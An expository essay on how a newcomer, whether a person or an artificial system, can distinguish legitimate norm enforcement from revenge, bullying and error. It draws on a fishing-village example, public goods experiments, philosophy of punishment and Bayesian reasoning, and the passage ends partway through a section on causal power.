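# Telling legitimate enforcement apart from retaliation, aggression and noise

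## What a sanction can mean to someone watching it

Social norms are the informal rules that members of a group expect one another to follow. Communities rarely write these rules down, so newcomers, whether children, immigrants, new employees or artificial systems built to work among people, have to infer most of them. Sanctions are an obvious source of evidence. A *sanction* is a response to someone's conduct that makes that person worse off or expresses disapproval, anything from a cold look to a beating. Someone who sees people in a queue shout at a man for walking to the front learns that they expect everyone to wait their turn.

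People also hurt one another for reasons unconnected with any rule, such as revenge, bullying or resentment of neighbours who make them look bad, and sometimes they hit the wrong person. A bystander who does not know the history may mistake these acts for enforcement and learn rules that do not exist. Philosophers, anthropologists, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on how to tell the difference, mostly on separate parts of the problem.

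### One cut net, five explanations

In an invented example, a newcomer moves to a fishing village. The village has a closed season, a few weeks in spring when no boat may go out, and a common store, to which each household gives part of its catch for the winter. Nobody has explained either to her. On her third morning, she sees one fisher cut another's net.

If the owner of the net fished in the closed season, cutting it was enforcement, and the newcomer may learn a real rule by asking what he did wrong. But four other explanations also fit what she saw. The owner may have humiliated the cutter's brother at a wedding the year before. The cutter may be stronger and pick on the owner because he can. The owner may have given so much to the common store that his neighbours looked stingy, and the cutter may be a neighbour who resented it. Or the cutter may have mistaken the net for somebody else's.

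Suppose the newcomer reads every sanction as enforcement. She will look for the rule that the owner broke, and she will find a candidate because he was bound to be doing something. In the case of the family quarrel, perhaps all she can see is that he had spread his net on the east side of the beach, so she concludes that the east side is off limits. Hearing about the wedding later may not help much, because she may decide that the village punishes rude jokes, when only one family minded. If a strong man is picking on a weak one, she will mainly notice who the target is, perhaps someone young, poor and without brothers. She may come to believe that men like him have no right to fish here, or that the cutter holds some office. If the cutter mistook the owner for someone else, nothing the owner did prompted the sanction, so a rule she infers from the hour he landed or the colour of his boat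 will be right only by accident.

The generous man's case is the worst. The newcomer concludes that the village disapproves of giving a lot to the store, which is nearly the opposite of what the villagers want, and she gives less. She may also begin to frown on others who give freely, because people who adopt a norm often become motivated to enforce it (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). She would then be sincerely trying to enforce a rule that nobody held before she arrived.

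People seem inclined to see rules where there are none. The same entry describes experiments in which children inferred a norm after seeing an action once. In other experiments it describes, children and adults in the United States and China learned that a behaviour was common in a group, then thought worse of members who behaved differently. These experiments concerned ordinary behaviour, not punishment, so they do not measure how often people misread a sanction, but they suggest that the newcomer would infer a rule from little evidence.

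The cut net has a real counterpart among lobster fishers in Maine, who defend fishing territories that the law does not recognise. Anyone who sets traps in the wrong place may lose them when somebody cuts the lines. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Backstory*, the anthropologist James Acheson explains that fog, darkness or a distance of 300 yards can hide who did it. An editorial in Maine's Sun Journal attributed a month of shootings, trap-cutting and boat-sinking to family or territorial disputes, which would look alike from a passing boat. The suspicion behind an attack may also be wrong. National Fisherman describes three lobstermen who sank another man's boat in 2016 because they thought he was hauling their gear, and a separate case in which someone interfered with a man's traps although there was no evidence that he had ever hauled any but his own.

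### The terms, and where they overlap

A *learner* is any person or artificial system that infers a community's norms from what it observes. It is looking for more than a regularity. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), holds that people prefer to conform to a social norm on the condition that they believe both that others will conform and that others think one ought to. A *descriptive norm* is only what most people in a group do, rather than what they approve of. In the encyclopedia's example, most people brush their teeth in the morning, but the habit does not depend on expecting others to do the same. If most boats in the village happen to be blue, a red one is unusual but breaks no social norm.

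"Punishment" is a trickier word than "sanction" because some definitions of it assume an answer to the newcomer's question. In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) recount a classic definition by the biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker, in which an individual harmed by a cheat accepts a temporary loss to make the cheat worse off, and the cheat then cooperates more with the punisher. Under that definition, harming someone innocent isn't punishment, and neither is harming a cheat who doesn't cooperate more afterwards. A newcomer who has seen only a knife and a net can't apply this definition. She needs a word for the act alone, and she can use "sanction", or "punishment" in the loose sense of accepting a loss to harm someone.

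*Legitimate enforcement* is a sanction that answers a breach of a norm the community holds, in a way and by a person the community accepts. If the owner did fish in the closed season but the village leaves such matters to its elders, or thinks a scolding is enough, the cutting answers a real breach but is not legitimate. Norms about who may punish whom, for what, how and how much are called *meta-norms*. They vary from place to place, but *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems* (Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues, 2024) reports one regularity from a study by Eriksson and colleagues: students in eight countries all rated punishment by a group as more appropriate than punishment by one person.

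*Retaliation*, or revenge, is harm done in return for harm to the punisher or someone close to them, whether or not anyone broke a norm. The wedding quarrel is an example. If the owner of the net now smashes the cutter's oars because the cutter punished him, that is *counter-punishment*, which means punishing someone for having punished. *Aggression* is harm done for dominance, competitive advantage or its own sake, so it includes bullying and spite. *Noise* covers sanctions that hit the wrong person or result from error, misperception or chance.

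*Second-party punishment* is punishment by the victim of an act, and *third-party punishment* is punishment by someone the act did not harm. Every setting also has a *background rate*, which is how often people there suffer sanctions for reasons other than a breach of the norm in question. For example, some people will lose their nets because of feuds, bullies or mistakes, whether or not they observe the closed season.

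These categories overlap. Suppose the owner fished in the closed season and took the fish from the cutter's usual grounds. The cutter cuts the net out of anger, and the whole village thinks the owner deserved it. The cutter has both retaliated and enforced the rule, and Raihani and Bshary's subtitle, "one tool, many uses", allows for further motives in the same act. The newcomer can still correctly infer that nobody may fish in those weeks, however angry the cutter was. His state of mind would be useful evidence, but she needs to know whether he would have cut the net without the breach and whether the village supports the response.

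The generous man's case can be reinterpreted in the same way, because some communities may have a norm against outdoing one's neighbours. In such a village, cutting the net of a man who gave too much would be enforcement, and a newcomer who dismissed it as envy would miss a rule that everyone else knew.

### Two questions in the word "legitimate"

Calling a sanction legitimate can mean that a community accepts it or that it is morally justified. Political philosophers make the same distinction about regimes. A regime is legitimate in the descriptive sense if the people under it believe in its authority, and in the normative sense if its power meets some standard of justification, whatever those people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber.

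The newcomer has to ask whether the cut net reveals a norm that the village holds, and whether that norm, or that way of upholding it, is a good one. Either answer can be yes while the other is no. If the village forbids widows to fish, and someone cuts the net of a widow who fished anyway, the cutting reveals a real but unjust norm. If the village tolerates fishing with poison, and one man who cannot bear it cuts a poisoner's net, he may be morally right, but the newcomer would be mistaken to infer that the village forbids poison, because she has seen only his own conviction.

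Learning a community's norms requires the descriptive sense of legitimacy, which is hard to apply to a particular cutting because most villagers will never have heard of it and will have no opinion about it. David Beetham, whom the encyclopedia quotes criticizing Weber, argues that a power relationship is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. On this view, one can ask whether the villagers' own standards would support the cutting, without polling them about it. The answer still depends on whose beliefs count. The encyclopedia also cites Tommie Shelby's observation that institutions often lack legitimacy in the eyes of oppressed minorities, and a newcomer who talks only to the cutter's friends will get a partial account.

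Law is a poor guide to either question. On the Maine island of Matinicus, a state licence for the surrounding zone does not make an outsider welcome. In Soundings' *Maine shooting has roots in a generations-old conflict*, Acheson gives the island's informal rule that you have to live there to fish there. State law also forbids interfering with a lobster trap. The Maine Legislature's *Molesting lobster gear* makes exceptions for the licensed owner, marine patrol officers and people with official authorisation, but not for islanders with a grievance. An islander who cuts an intruder's lines breaks state law, but he may be upholding a norm that his neighbours share.

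### The public goods game with punishment

Much of the experimental evidence on punishment comes from a game that works like the village's common store. Economists call it the *public goods game*. In the version that Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used, four players each receive 20 tokens, which they later exchange for real money. Each decides privately, at the same time as the others, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put in nothing. A player's earnings are therefore

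20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

Other experimenters describe the same game differently. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, for example, describes multiplying the contributions by 1.6 and dividing the result equally among the four players, so each again receives 0.4 per unit contributed.

If nobody contributes, everyone ends with the 20 tokens they started with. If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. But a *free rider*, who keeps his 20 tokens while the other three contribute theirs, earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and leaves them with 24 each. Contributing a token always costs the contributor a net 0.6, whatever the others do, and brings the group 1.6. A player's interest conflicts with the group's whenever the return per token is below 1 for each player but above 1 for all the players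 combined. With four players, that means an individual return between 0.25 and 1.

In the punishment stage, which comes next, players see what each of the others contributed and may assign up to 10 deduction points to any other player. Each point costs the player who assigns it one token and takes three from the target. Free riding on three full contributors earns a player 44 tokens, 12 more than the 32 he would have earned by joining them, so four points from the rest of the group cancel the gain. If each of the three contributors assigns him two points, the free rider drops to 26 tokens, less than he would have earned by contributing, and the punishers drop to 22.

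In a single round, the punishers get nothing back for what they spend. But Herrmann and colleagues kept the same four people together for ten rounds. If a free rider switches from contributing nothing to contributing everything, each of the other three gains 8 tokens a round, including any who did not punish.

Unlike the newcomer in the village, the experimenter has a complete record of what everyone in the game contributed and who punished whom, and can sort punishments by the target's conduct. Herrmann and colleagues compare the target with the punisher. If the target contributed less, they call it punishment of free riding. If the target contributed as much or more, they call it *antisocial punishment*, and in some places people punished such targets as harshly as free riders. Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014), in *Justine Effect*, use the term more narrowly, only for punishment of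 those who contribute most in the group. If a player who gave 5 tokens punishes one who gave 10, and someone else in the group gave 20, the punishment is antisocial only under Herrmann and colleagues' definition.

Under either definition, the label depends on what the players contributed and doesn't show why one punished the other. The player who gave 5 may have punished the one who gave 10 out of resentment, or to get him to give 20. Each point also costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target, which always improves the punisher's relative position, so he may only have wanted to come out ahead.

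The game can also test directly whether people will enforce a norm that harms them. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) lowered each player's return from a contributed unit to 0.2, so the four players together got back only 0.8 units for every unit contributed. The group therefore earned most when nobody contributed. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round without a punishment stage and 3.4 with one. Low contributors received most of the punishment, and average earnings over the experiment fell by 10.8 units. Counter-punishment is an unlikely explanation, since players did not learn who had punished them and the experimenters reshuffled the identifying labels every round.

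Abbink and colleagues then showed the instructions to people in a second experiment and paid them for guessing how others would rate each possible contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing, the choice that served the group best, as very inappropriate. Abbink and colleagues concede that this method cannot fully separate a shared norm from a moral conviction that many people hold individually. If it was a norm, a learner who inferred from the fines that the group expected contributions would have been right, but would have learned a rule that made the group's members poorer.

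## How philosophy, law and anthropology separate enforcement from revenge

The newcomer on the beach has no experimenter's record of who did what, so she needs signs she can see or hear. Philosophers, lawyers and anthropologists have proposed many ways to tell enforcement from revenge or plain force. But most of them wanted to know what justifies punishment or what counts as law, and they seldom asked whether an outsider could see the difference.

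### Retribution and revenge

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick drew five contrasts between revenge and retribution, by which he meant deserved punishment for a wrong. Levy, in *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism* (2014), quotes them:

- Retribution answers a wrong, while revenge may answer any injury or slight.
- The seriousness of the wrong limits retribution from within. Revenge need have no such limit.
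- Revenge is personal. The avenger acts because of what someone did to him, his father or his group, whereas a person exacting retribution needs no tie to the victim.
- The avenger takes pleasure in the other's suffering. Someone exacting retribution may feel nothing in particular, or may feel pleasure at justice being done.
- Retribution commits whoever exacts it to general principles that call for punishment in similar cases. An avenger need not punish the same act when others suffer it, or even every time he suffers it himself.

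The contrast in emotion helps the newcomer least, because she cannot reliably see whether someone feels pleasure. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, also thinks Nozick was wrong to make pleasure part of the definition of revenge. He imagines a parent who kills her child's murderer because she cannot bear for him to go on living, and who takes no pleasure in it. A person can also be calm and still be taking revenge. *Understanding revenge. Beliefs, goals and emotions of the avenger* rejects the usual picture of revenge as an impulsive act driven by anger alone, and considers shame and guilt as well.

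Asking whether the owner of the net did wrong or merely injured the cutter is circular, because the newcomer is still trying to find out what counts as a wrong in this village. Philosophers also disagree about whether revenge responds to a wrong or only to an injury. Rosebury reports that Charles Barton thinks revenge logically requires a judgement that the other person did wrong, while Suzanne Uniacke defines it as payback for an injury, whether or not the injury was wrong. Rosebury's own definition leaves the question open. He defines revenge as deliberately injuring someone out of resentment at an injury that person did to the avenger or to someone else.

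The newcomer can probably find out whether the cutter had a personal stake. Stainton (2006), in *Revenge*, lists an earlier harm that provokes the act as one element of revenge, so if she asks around and nobody knows of such a harm, revenge becomes less likely. Finding one proves little, because victims enforce norms too, and in a small village almost anyone may be related to a victim. Levy argues that a crime victimises the whole society whose law it breaks, and that even the state therefore takes revenge when it punishes. By the same reasoning, any villager could say that a boat fishing in the closed season harmed him by reducing next year's catch.

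An observer can detect a limit on severity only by comparing cases. Revenge can be pedantically proportionate, as in Rosebury's example of a Laurel and Hardy film in which two shopkeepers take turns damaging each other's goods. People who agree that a punishment should fit the offence may also disagree about how much is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes philosophers who doubt that anyone can say much about proportion beyond generalities, such as that murder is graver than robbery. It replies that ranking offences may still narrow the choice of punishment considerably. The newcomer therefore can't learn about limits from one cut net. She would have to see whether people lose less for setting out a day early than for fishing all month. Even that pattern could be revenge, since avengers also hit harder when they have suffered more, so she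 should look for cases in which a grave breach barely harmed the person who responded to it.

Generality is a more promising test. If three boats went out in the closed season, and the net-cutter knew about all three but cut only the nets of the man who had humiliated his brother, he probably wasn't acting to enforce the season. The newcomer can notice this only if she knows about the other two boats. Nozick was also describing the commitments people make, which they do not always keep. A village may really have a closed season and still enforce it only against men who have no brothers to defend them.

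According to Levy, Barton rejects all five of Nozick's contrasts, and Leo Zaibert argues that punishment looks better than revenge only if one defines punishment as just and revenge as unjust. Levy adds that the contrasts don't rule out vengeance as the motive for criminal punishment. Nozick's view may have been close to that of these critics, since *Nozick's Revenge* notes how important he considered the analogy between retribution and revenge. The critics mostly dispute which practice is nobler and what motivates it. The newcomer can accept their criticisms, because an angry man who cuts every net he finds at sea in the closed season still gives her better evidence of a rule than a calm man who cuts only one.

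### Condemnation and criticism

In a 1965 essay, the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg distinguished punishment from mere penalties, such as parking tickets, by what it communicates. *Punishment as Language* quotes him as calling punishment a "conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation", and of disapproval, by the punishing authority or the people in whose name it punishes. Lecture notes from Pomona College point out that he was describing the practice, not trying to justify it.

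The newcomer could hear condemnation in the cutter's shouts, but avengers express resentment too. She would learn more from noticing whom he claims to speak for. He might shout "We don't fish in April" or "That's for my brother" with equal anger, but only the first mentions a rule. Feinberg, in a passage quoted in Reeves's *What Punishment Expresses*, remarked that it is easy to show that punishment symbolises something but much harder to say exactly what. Silence would also tell her little, since a parking ticket enforces a real rule with hardly any reproach. The Stanford entry treats censure as something punishment ought to convey, not as part of the concept, because people can also punish simply to deter.

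The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules from intimidation. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin had described laws as a sovereign's commands backed by threats. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart objected that this would make the law like a gunman's demand on a larger scale. A gunman can force his victim to hand over his money, but the victim has no obligation to do so. According to EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart*, Austin's account omits that rules imposing obligations set standards of conduct and justify coercive sanctions against people who breach them.

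People who accept a rule take what Hart called the *internal point of view*. They guide their own conduct by the rule and treat a breach as a reason for criticism, though they need not think the rule morally good. An outsider cannot see acceptance but can hear people use the rule to make demands, find fault and admit fault.

Suppose the strongest man in a fishing village cuts the net of anyone who lands at his favourite spot on the beach. People will keep away, which from a distance looks like obedience to a rule. When he is gone they will probably use the spot, and nobody will scold them. But if the village has a rule against fishing in the closed season, villagers will grumble about any boat that goes out then, even one whose owner is bigger than they are. The owner may say he thought the season had ended, an excuse he would hardly bother with unless he expected people to care. A man who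 cuts nets to enforce the closed season will also keep his own boat ashore. A newcomer trying to tell the two cases apart still has to allow for fear, because people who live with a bully may learn to talk about his wishes as if they were rules. She should listen to them when he is out of earshot.

The newcomer can also compare the targets. The Stanford entry says punishment must respond to something a person did or failed to do. Someone who harms people for their ethnicity or appearance may be oppressing them, but he is mistaken if he thinks he is punishing them. If the men who lose nets have their poverty in common but not anything they did, she has probably been watching a bully.

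### Who may use force

The philosopher Brink (2005), answering a reader's question about where justice ends and revenge begins, says that even proportionate retribution smacks of revenge when a private citizen exacts it. By that standard, all enforcement in a village without police or courts would be revenge, because everyone there is a private citizen.

In 1954, the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel defined a social norm as legal if people regularly meet a breach with physical force or the threat of it, and if whoever uses the force has the "socially recognized privilege of so acting". *Definitions of Law and Empirical Questions* reproduces this definition and Max Weber's, which requires a staff of people who hold themselves specially ready to coerce. A village without constables has no law in Weber's sense, but a villager who uses force against someone who breaches a norm may be acting lawfully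 in Hoebel's sense if the community recognizes his privilege to do so.

But a privilege is harder to see than a uniform, so the newcomer would have to infer it from whether the owner's friends leave the cutter alone afterwards and whether people bring him their next complaint. The complaints are better evidence. People also leave a bully alone, but few take their grievances to a man they only fear. Hoebel's definition is also limited for her purposes because it covers only physical force, and much of what she sees will be scolding and cold looks.

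Leopold Pospíšil, an anthropologist who worked among the Kapauku Papuans of New Guinea, looked for features that law has everywhere. He compared thirty-two cultures in detail and surveyed sixty-three more, and in 1958 he proposed four attributes of law. There must be an authority whose decisions people follow. The authority must intend to decide similar cases the same way, which he called the intention of universal application. The decision must state what one party owes and the other may claim, which he called *obligatio*. And there must be a sanction.

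The intention of universal application resembles the generality that Nozick later assigned to retribution, although Pospíšil reached it by studying disputes and Nozick by analysing concepts. The newcomer can't see an intention any more than she can see a feeling, but if an authority gives reasons, she can learn something from a single case. If an elder says that a man must forfeit his net because he fished before the season opened, she can predict that the next man who fishes early will lose his net too, and then see whether he does.

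Stated rules can also mislead her, though they are good evidence when the sanctions match them. Pospisil (2016) complains that English uses one word, "law", for two things that Latin separates: *lex*, an explicit general rule, and *ius*, the law that courts enforce. The Kapauku, he says, also make this distinction, with the terms *daamana* and *boko duwata mana*. The village's elders might recite a rule against landing undersized fish even though it hasn't been enforced for thirty years. Everyone might also uphold a closed season that nobody has ever put into words.

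Anthropologists have disagreed about how large a group this recognition must come from. *Eskimo Law in Light of Self and Group Interest* describes the disagreement over Arctic societies. Pospíšil suggested examining law at the level of each group involved. Van den Steenhoven, who did not count a family head's authority as law, found no legal structures among the Caribou Eskimos at any higher level. A learner needs to know which group holds the norm she has found, even if she doesn't decide whether to call it law. A father who takes away his son's oars for a week may be enforcing a rule of one household, and the family next door may have no such rule.

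### What the punisher wants others to believe

Giardini, Andrighetto and Conte (2010), in *A cognitive model of punishment*, separate revenge, punishment and sanction by the punisher's beliefs and goals. They use "sanction" more narrowly than usual, only for a response that aims to make people respect a norm.

Their avenger believes that the offence was intentional, that the target was mainly responsible, and that he has something to restore, such as his honour. He wants the target to suffer, and he wants the target and any onlookers to believe that he fights back when attacked. He may deter future attacks without thinking about deterrence.

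In this account, the punisher also looks to the future. He wants to harm the target, either in proportion to the offence or to maintain his own place in a dominance hierarchy, and he wants the target to expect more harm if he offends again. The sanctioner wants to teach. He believes someone has violated a norm, and he wants the target and onlookers to believe that the norm exists and that the target broke it. Ideally, they will then comply because it is a norm, not only because they fear him.

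On this model, the avenger and the sanctioner both need an audience, so acting in public does not distinguish enforcement from revenge. The difference is in what the audience must learn. An avenger who cuts a net restores his honour only if onlookers learn that he did it, while a sanctioner teaches them something only if they learn why it was cut. A Maine lobsterman who cuts traps in fog gives up the chance to restore his honour, but he may still teach a lesson if everyone knows whose water the traps were in.

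The model is a conceptual proposal, and Giardini and colleagues planned experiments but present none that test it. It also groups retribution, deterrence and dominance under "punishment", so it does not cleanly separate an enforcer from a bully. *An evolutionary account of reactions to a wrong*, by Andrighetto, Giardini and Conte, treats the three responses as one integrated set, which fits the ordinary case of a man who wants both to get even and to teach a lesson. An avenger who knows that the village respects rules also has good reason to cite a rule when he takes revenge.

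### Five observable marks

Once one leaves out everything that the newcomer could find only by reading minds, five marks remain.

| Mark | What she could look for | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Generality across offenders | Others who did the same thing lose nets too, whoever they are, and those who did not do it keep theirs | A village may enforce a real rule only against weak people |
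| A limit on severity | Graver breaches cost more, and someone restrains a punisher who goes too far | Avengers may also return exactly what they got |
| A stated rule | People can name the rule beforehand, and give the same answer when she asks them separately | An avenger may invent a rule afterwards, and people may recite rules that nobody enforces |
| A recognised punisher | People bring this person their complaints, and would object if someone else acted | People defer to those they fear, and recognition may stop at one family |
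| Acceptance by bystanders | People with no stake side with the punisher and find fault with the target | Fear or ignorance may keep them quiet |

Generality and acceptance matter most. Legitimate enforcement requires the sanction to be connected both to what the target did, through generality, and to the community, through acceptance. Recognition and acceptance overlap, because the newcomer recognises an accepted punisher largely by watching bystanders. If she counts the two as independent evidence, she will be too confident. Her prior beliefs will also matter. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes experiments in which people's initial beliefs about an authority affected what they concluded from its punishments.

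### When violence is itself moral

The list would be of little use if avengers and bullies were usually enforcing norms themselves. *Crime as Social Control* (Black, 1983) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Black, a sociologist, uses the term *self-help* for expressing a grievance through unilateral aggression, such as violence or the destruction of property. He argues that much of what the modern United States treats as crime resembles the self-help of traditional societies, although many people believe that law largely replaced self-help in the West during the Middle Ages.

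The anthropologist Alan Fiske and his co-author Tage Rai make a bolder claim, that most violence is morally motivated. *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships* (Fiske and Rai, 2014) proposes that violent people intend to make a relationship match their idea of what it ought to be. According to The Marshall Project's *Can Violence Be Virtuous* (2015), their examples include police shootings, gang violence, rape, warfare and football. A review in Times Higher Education adds the armed bank robber, who in Fiske and Rai's account may want to raise his moral standing among his peers or get even with rivals.

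Fiske and Rai acknowledge in their chapter *The prevailing wisdom* that people typically have many conflicting motives at once. According to another chapter of *Virtuous Violence* (2014), their thesis would be refuted if psychopaths, who largely lack moral emotions, were found to commit most violence. But the thesis could pass that test and still be false, because people who are not psychopaths can hurt others out of greed or fear.

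If Fiske and Rai are even partly right, the newcomer should not treat moral conviction as a sign of enforcement. A man avenging his brother feels justified, and so, perhaps, does a strong man who thinks weaker men owe him deference, or a stingy neighbour who thinks a generous one is showing off. All of them may be indignant and talk about right and wrong. But Fiske and Rai's claim is about what the violent person thinks is right, while legitimate enforcement depends on what the community thinks. A man can sincerely believe in a rule that nobody outside his family holds. The best questions for the newcomer to ask are whether other people would have responded to the same conduct in the same way, and whether people with no stake in the matter approve.

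Black's argument is harder to set aside, because the community can support self-help. In a place like Matinicus, a newcomer who dismissed every cut net as a crime because no official had ordered it would ignore good evidence. She should look for a punisher whom the village recognises, whether or not he holds an office.

There is some evidence that law and informal sanctions can draw on the same morality. The sociologist Cooney used interviews about homicide cases to compare how the law and ordinary people treated killers, and the two looked remarkably similar. People sometimes threatened or attacked the killers and people close to them, but most often they avoided them. Almost everyone condemns killing, so the agreement may not extend to closed seasons. Avoidance is still useful to the newcomer because she can see it. The neighbours probably think the owner of the net deserved to lose it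 if they stop sitting with him, but not if they stop sitting with the cutter.

### Revenge as a duty

Revenge that a community requires is the hardest case for the list. Suppose the village expects a man to answer an insult to his brother by cutting one of the offender's nets. Everyone can state the rule, which limits him to one net and makes him the proper person to act, and the bystanders approve. The cutting is still revenge, because he is harming someone in return for a harm done to his brother.

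It lacks generality across offenders. Nobody else would cut a net over this insult, and the cutter would do nothing if the same man insulted another family. If the insulted man had no brother, the joker would face no retaliation. The target may not even have told the joke, since Giardini and colleagues note that avengers may strike at an offender's relatives.

The newcomer can still learn from such a cutting, but mainly that the cutter had a duty to take revenge. Families had a similar duty under the Kanun, the customary law of northern Albania and Kosovo. Giardini and colleagues say that under it a family could not restore its honour if it shirked revenge or took it improperly. The newcomer learns less about what the net's owner should have done. If the owner told the joke, the village at least accepts an insult as grounds for cutting a net, so she has reason to avoid insulting people. If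 his cousin told it, nothing the owner did explains his loss. She could ask the villagers whom they would have blamed if nobody had cut the net. If they name the brother, she has found a duty to avenge. If people whose families the joker never insulted also speak badly of him, she has probably found a rule about jokes as well.

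## What probability theory says a learner needs to observe

The five marks rarely appear together. The newcomer may see a respected man cut a net over a rule that nobody can state, and must then decide how much to change her mind. She needs only the idea of probability to work this out, provided she also keeps track of the times when nothing seems to happen.

### One cut net

The learner wants to know whether the village has a closed season. She sees a boat go out in April and, a few days later, sees someone cut its owner's net. Let *e* be the probability that, if there is a closed season, an owner who goes out loses his net for doing so. *e* may be low even in a strict village, because many breaches go unnoticed. Let *b* be the background rate, the probability that he would lose a net in those few days for any other reason.

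Without a closed season, he loses the net with probability *b*. With a closed season, he keeps it only if he escapes both dangers. If the dangers are independent, that happens with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*), so he loses the net with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) = *e* + *b* − *eb*.

The odds of a norm are the probability that it exists divided by the probability that it does not, so someone who thinks the two equally likely has odds of 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing it if the norm exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the norm does not exist. A sanction therefore multiplies the odds by

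(e + b − eb) / b.

Suppose *e* is 0.3 and the newcomer starts with even odds. In a peaceful village, where *b* is 0.05, the cut net multiplies the odds by 0.335 / 0.05 = 6.7, which raises her belief to 6.7 / 7.7, or 87%. In a quarrelsome village, where *b* is 0.3, it multiplies the odds by only 0.51 / 0.3 = 1.7, which raises her belief to 63%.

Even odds are a high starting probability, because the owner was doing many things that week and most of them were surely allowed. If she had given the closed season a probability of 5%, the cut net in the peaceful village would raise it to 26%. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) fitted a model of this general kind to human observers, with the punisher's own desires as the rival explanation.

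### Three cut nets

Suppose three people with no connection to one another each cut the nets of a different April boat in the quarrelsome village. Each cutting multiplies the odds by 1.7, so together they multiply them by 1.7³, or 4.9, and her belief rises to 83%.

She may multiply in this way only if the cuttings are independent both when the norm exists and when it does not. Three cuttings of the same owner's net by one man are not independent. Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that he hates the owner and cuts the net at every opportunity. If the village has a closed season, there is also a probability of 0.3 that he cuts the net at every opportunity to enforce it. Three cuttings then have the same probability as one, 0.3 without the norm and 0.51 with it, so her belief stays at 63%. If a man with a grudge acts on it only nine times in ten, one cutting brings her to 64% and three bring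 her to 67%.

Repetition can even be evidence against the norm. A man who enforces the season on three occasions in ten, deciding afresh each time, will seldom do so three times in a row, while a man who acts on a grudge every time will. If those are the possibilities, her belief in the norm after three cuttings is about 52%, lower than after one.

Different cutters may not be independent either, because they may be brothers, have heard the same false rumour, or all dislike the same owner. The newcomer learns most when people who have not discussed the matter punish targets who have little in common except that they did the same thing.

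### Boats that keep their nets

An April boat whose owner keeps his net is evidence too. He keeps it with probability 1 − b if there is no closed season and (1 − e)(1 − b) if there is one. Dividing the probability with the norm by the probability without it cancels 1 − b and leaves

1 − e.

The background rate cancels out, so with *e* at 0.3, each unpunished boat multiplies the odds by 0.7 in either village. A newcomer who starts at even odds falls to 41% after one such boat. She needs some idea of how often the village would punish a breach, but she does not need to know about its feuds.

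| Background rate | Belief after one sanction | Belief after three sanctions by unconnected people | Belief after one unpunished act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 99.7% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 98% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 63% | 41% |

*All rows assume even odds at the start and e = 0.3.*

Suppose that ten boats went out in April in the quarrelsome village, and three owners lost their nets to unconnected cutters while seven did not. If the newcomer counts only the cut nets, her belief reaches 83%. If she also multiplies the odds by 0.7 for each of the seven whole nets, the odds fall to 0.40 and her belief to 29%. The lower figure is sensible because three in ten people there lose their nets anyway. She is likely to count only the cut nets if she learns about the village from gossip, because people tell stories about cut nets and not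 about nets that stayed whole.

An unpunished act counts as evidence only if somebody had a chance to punish it. If a boat goes out in fog and nobody knows, *e* for that trip is close to 0 and the odds should hardly change. Avoidance is also a form of punishment, so an owner whose neighbours now avoid him has been punished.

### Estimating the background rate

The newcomer cannot know *b* when she arrives, and a wrong guess can make her far too confident. If she mistakes the quarrelsome village for a peaceful one and assumes a rate of 0.05, she reaches 96% instead of 29% after the same ten boats.

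She can estimate the rate by watching people who did not do the act. Owners who stay ashore in April may lose nets too, but not for breaking a closed season. Suppose that 51 of every 100 owners who go out lose their nets, and 30 of every 100 who stay ashore do. The difference, 21 in 100, understates *e*, because some of the men whom the village would have punished over the season would have lost their nets in any case. Of the 100 who went out, about 30 would have lost them anyway. The season could make a difference only to the other 70, and 21 of those lost their nets. So

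e = (0.51 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.3.

In *From Covariation to Causation* (1997), the psychologist Patricia Cheng derived this formula for causes and effects in general. She called the result *causal power*, meaning the probability that a cause produces an effect when the cause is present. She proposed that people use a rough, unspoken version of the formula in everyday judgements. In the village, the candidate cause is going out in April and the effect is losing a net.

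The formula is undefined when the effect always happens. Cheng recalls a doctor who tested her for food allergies by scratching her back and putting a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out at every spot, but she turned out to be allergic to the scratches themselves, so the test could not show which foods caused a reaction. Likewise, if bullies cut everybody's nets every month, both rates are 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so a newcomer learns nothing about the village's rules from seeing nets cut.

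Small samples are a more ordinary problem. A gap between 51% and 30% is unlikely to be due to chance if each group has a hundred owners, but chance would often produce a gap that large if each group had only ten.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

Cheng's formula assumes that causes act independently and that the other causes are equally common whether the candidate cause is present or absent. Cheng illustrates the second assumption with someone who notices that mothers who breast-feed are more absent-minded than mothers who do not. The breast-feeding mothers may also be getting up more at night, and the lost sleep could explain the difference. Luhmann and Ahn (2005), in *The Meaning and Computation of Causal Power*, question whether anyone's circumstances ever meet these assumptions.

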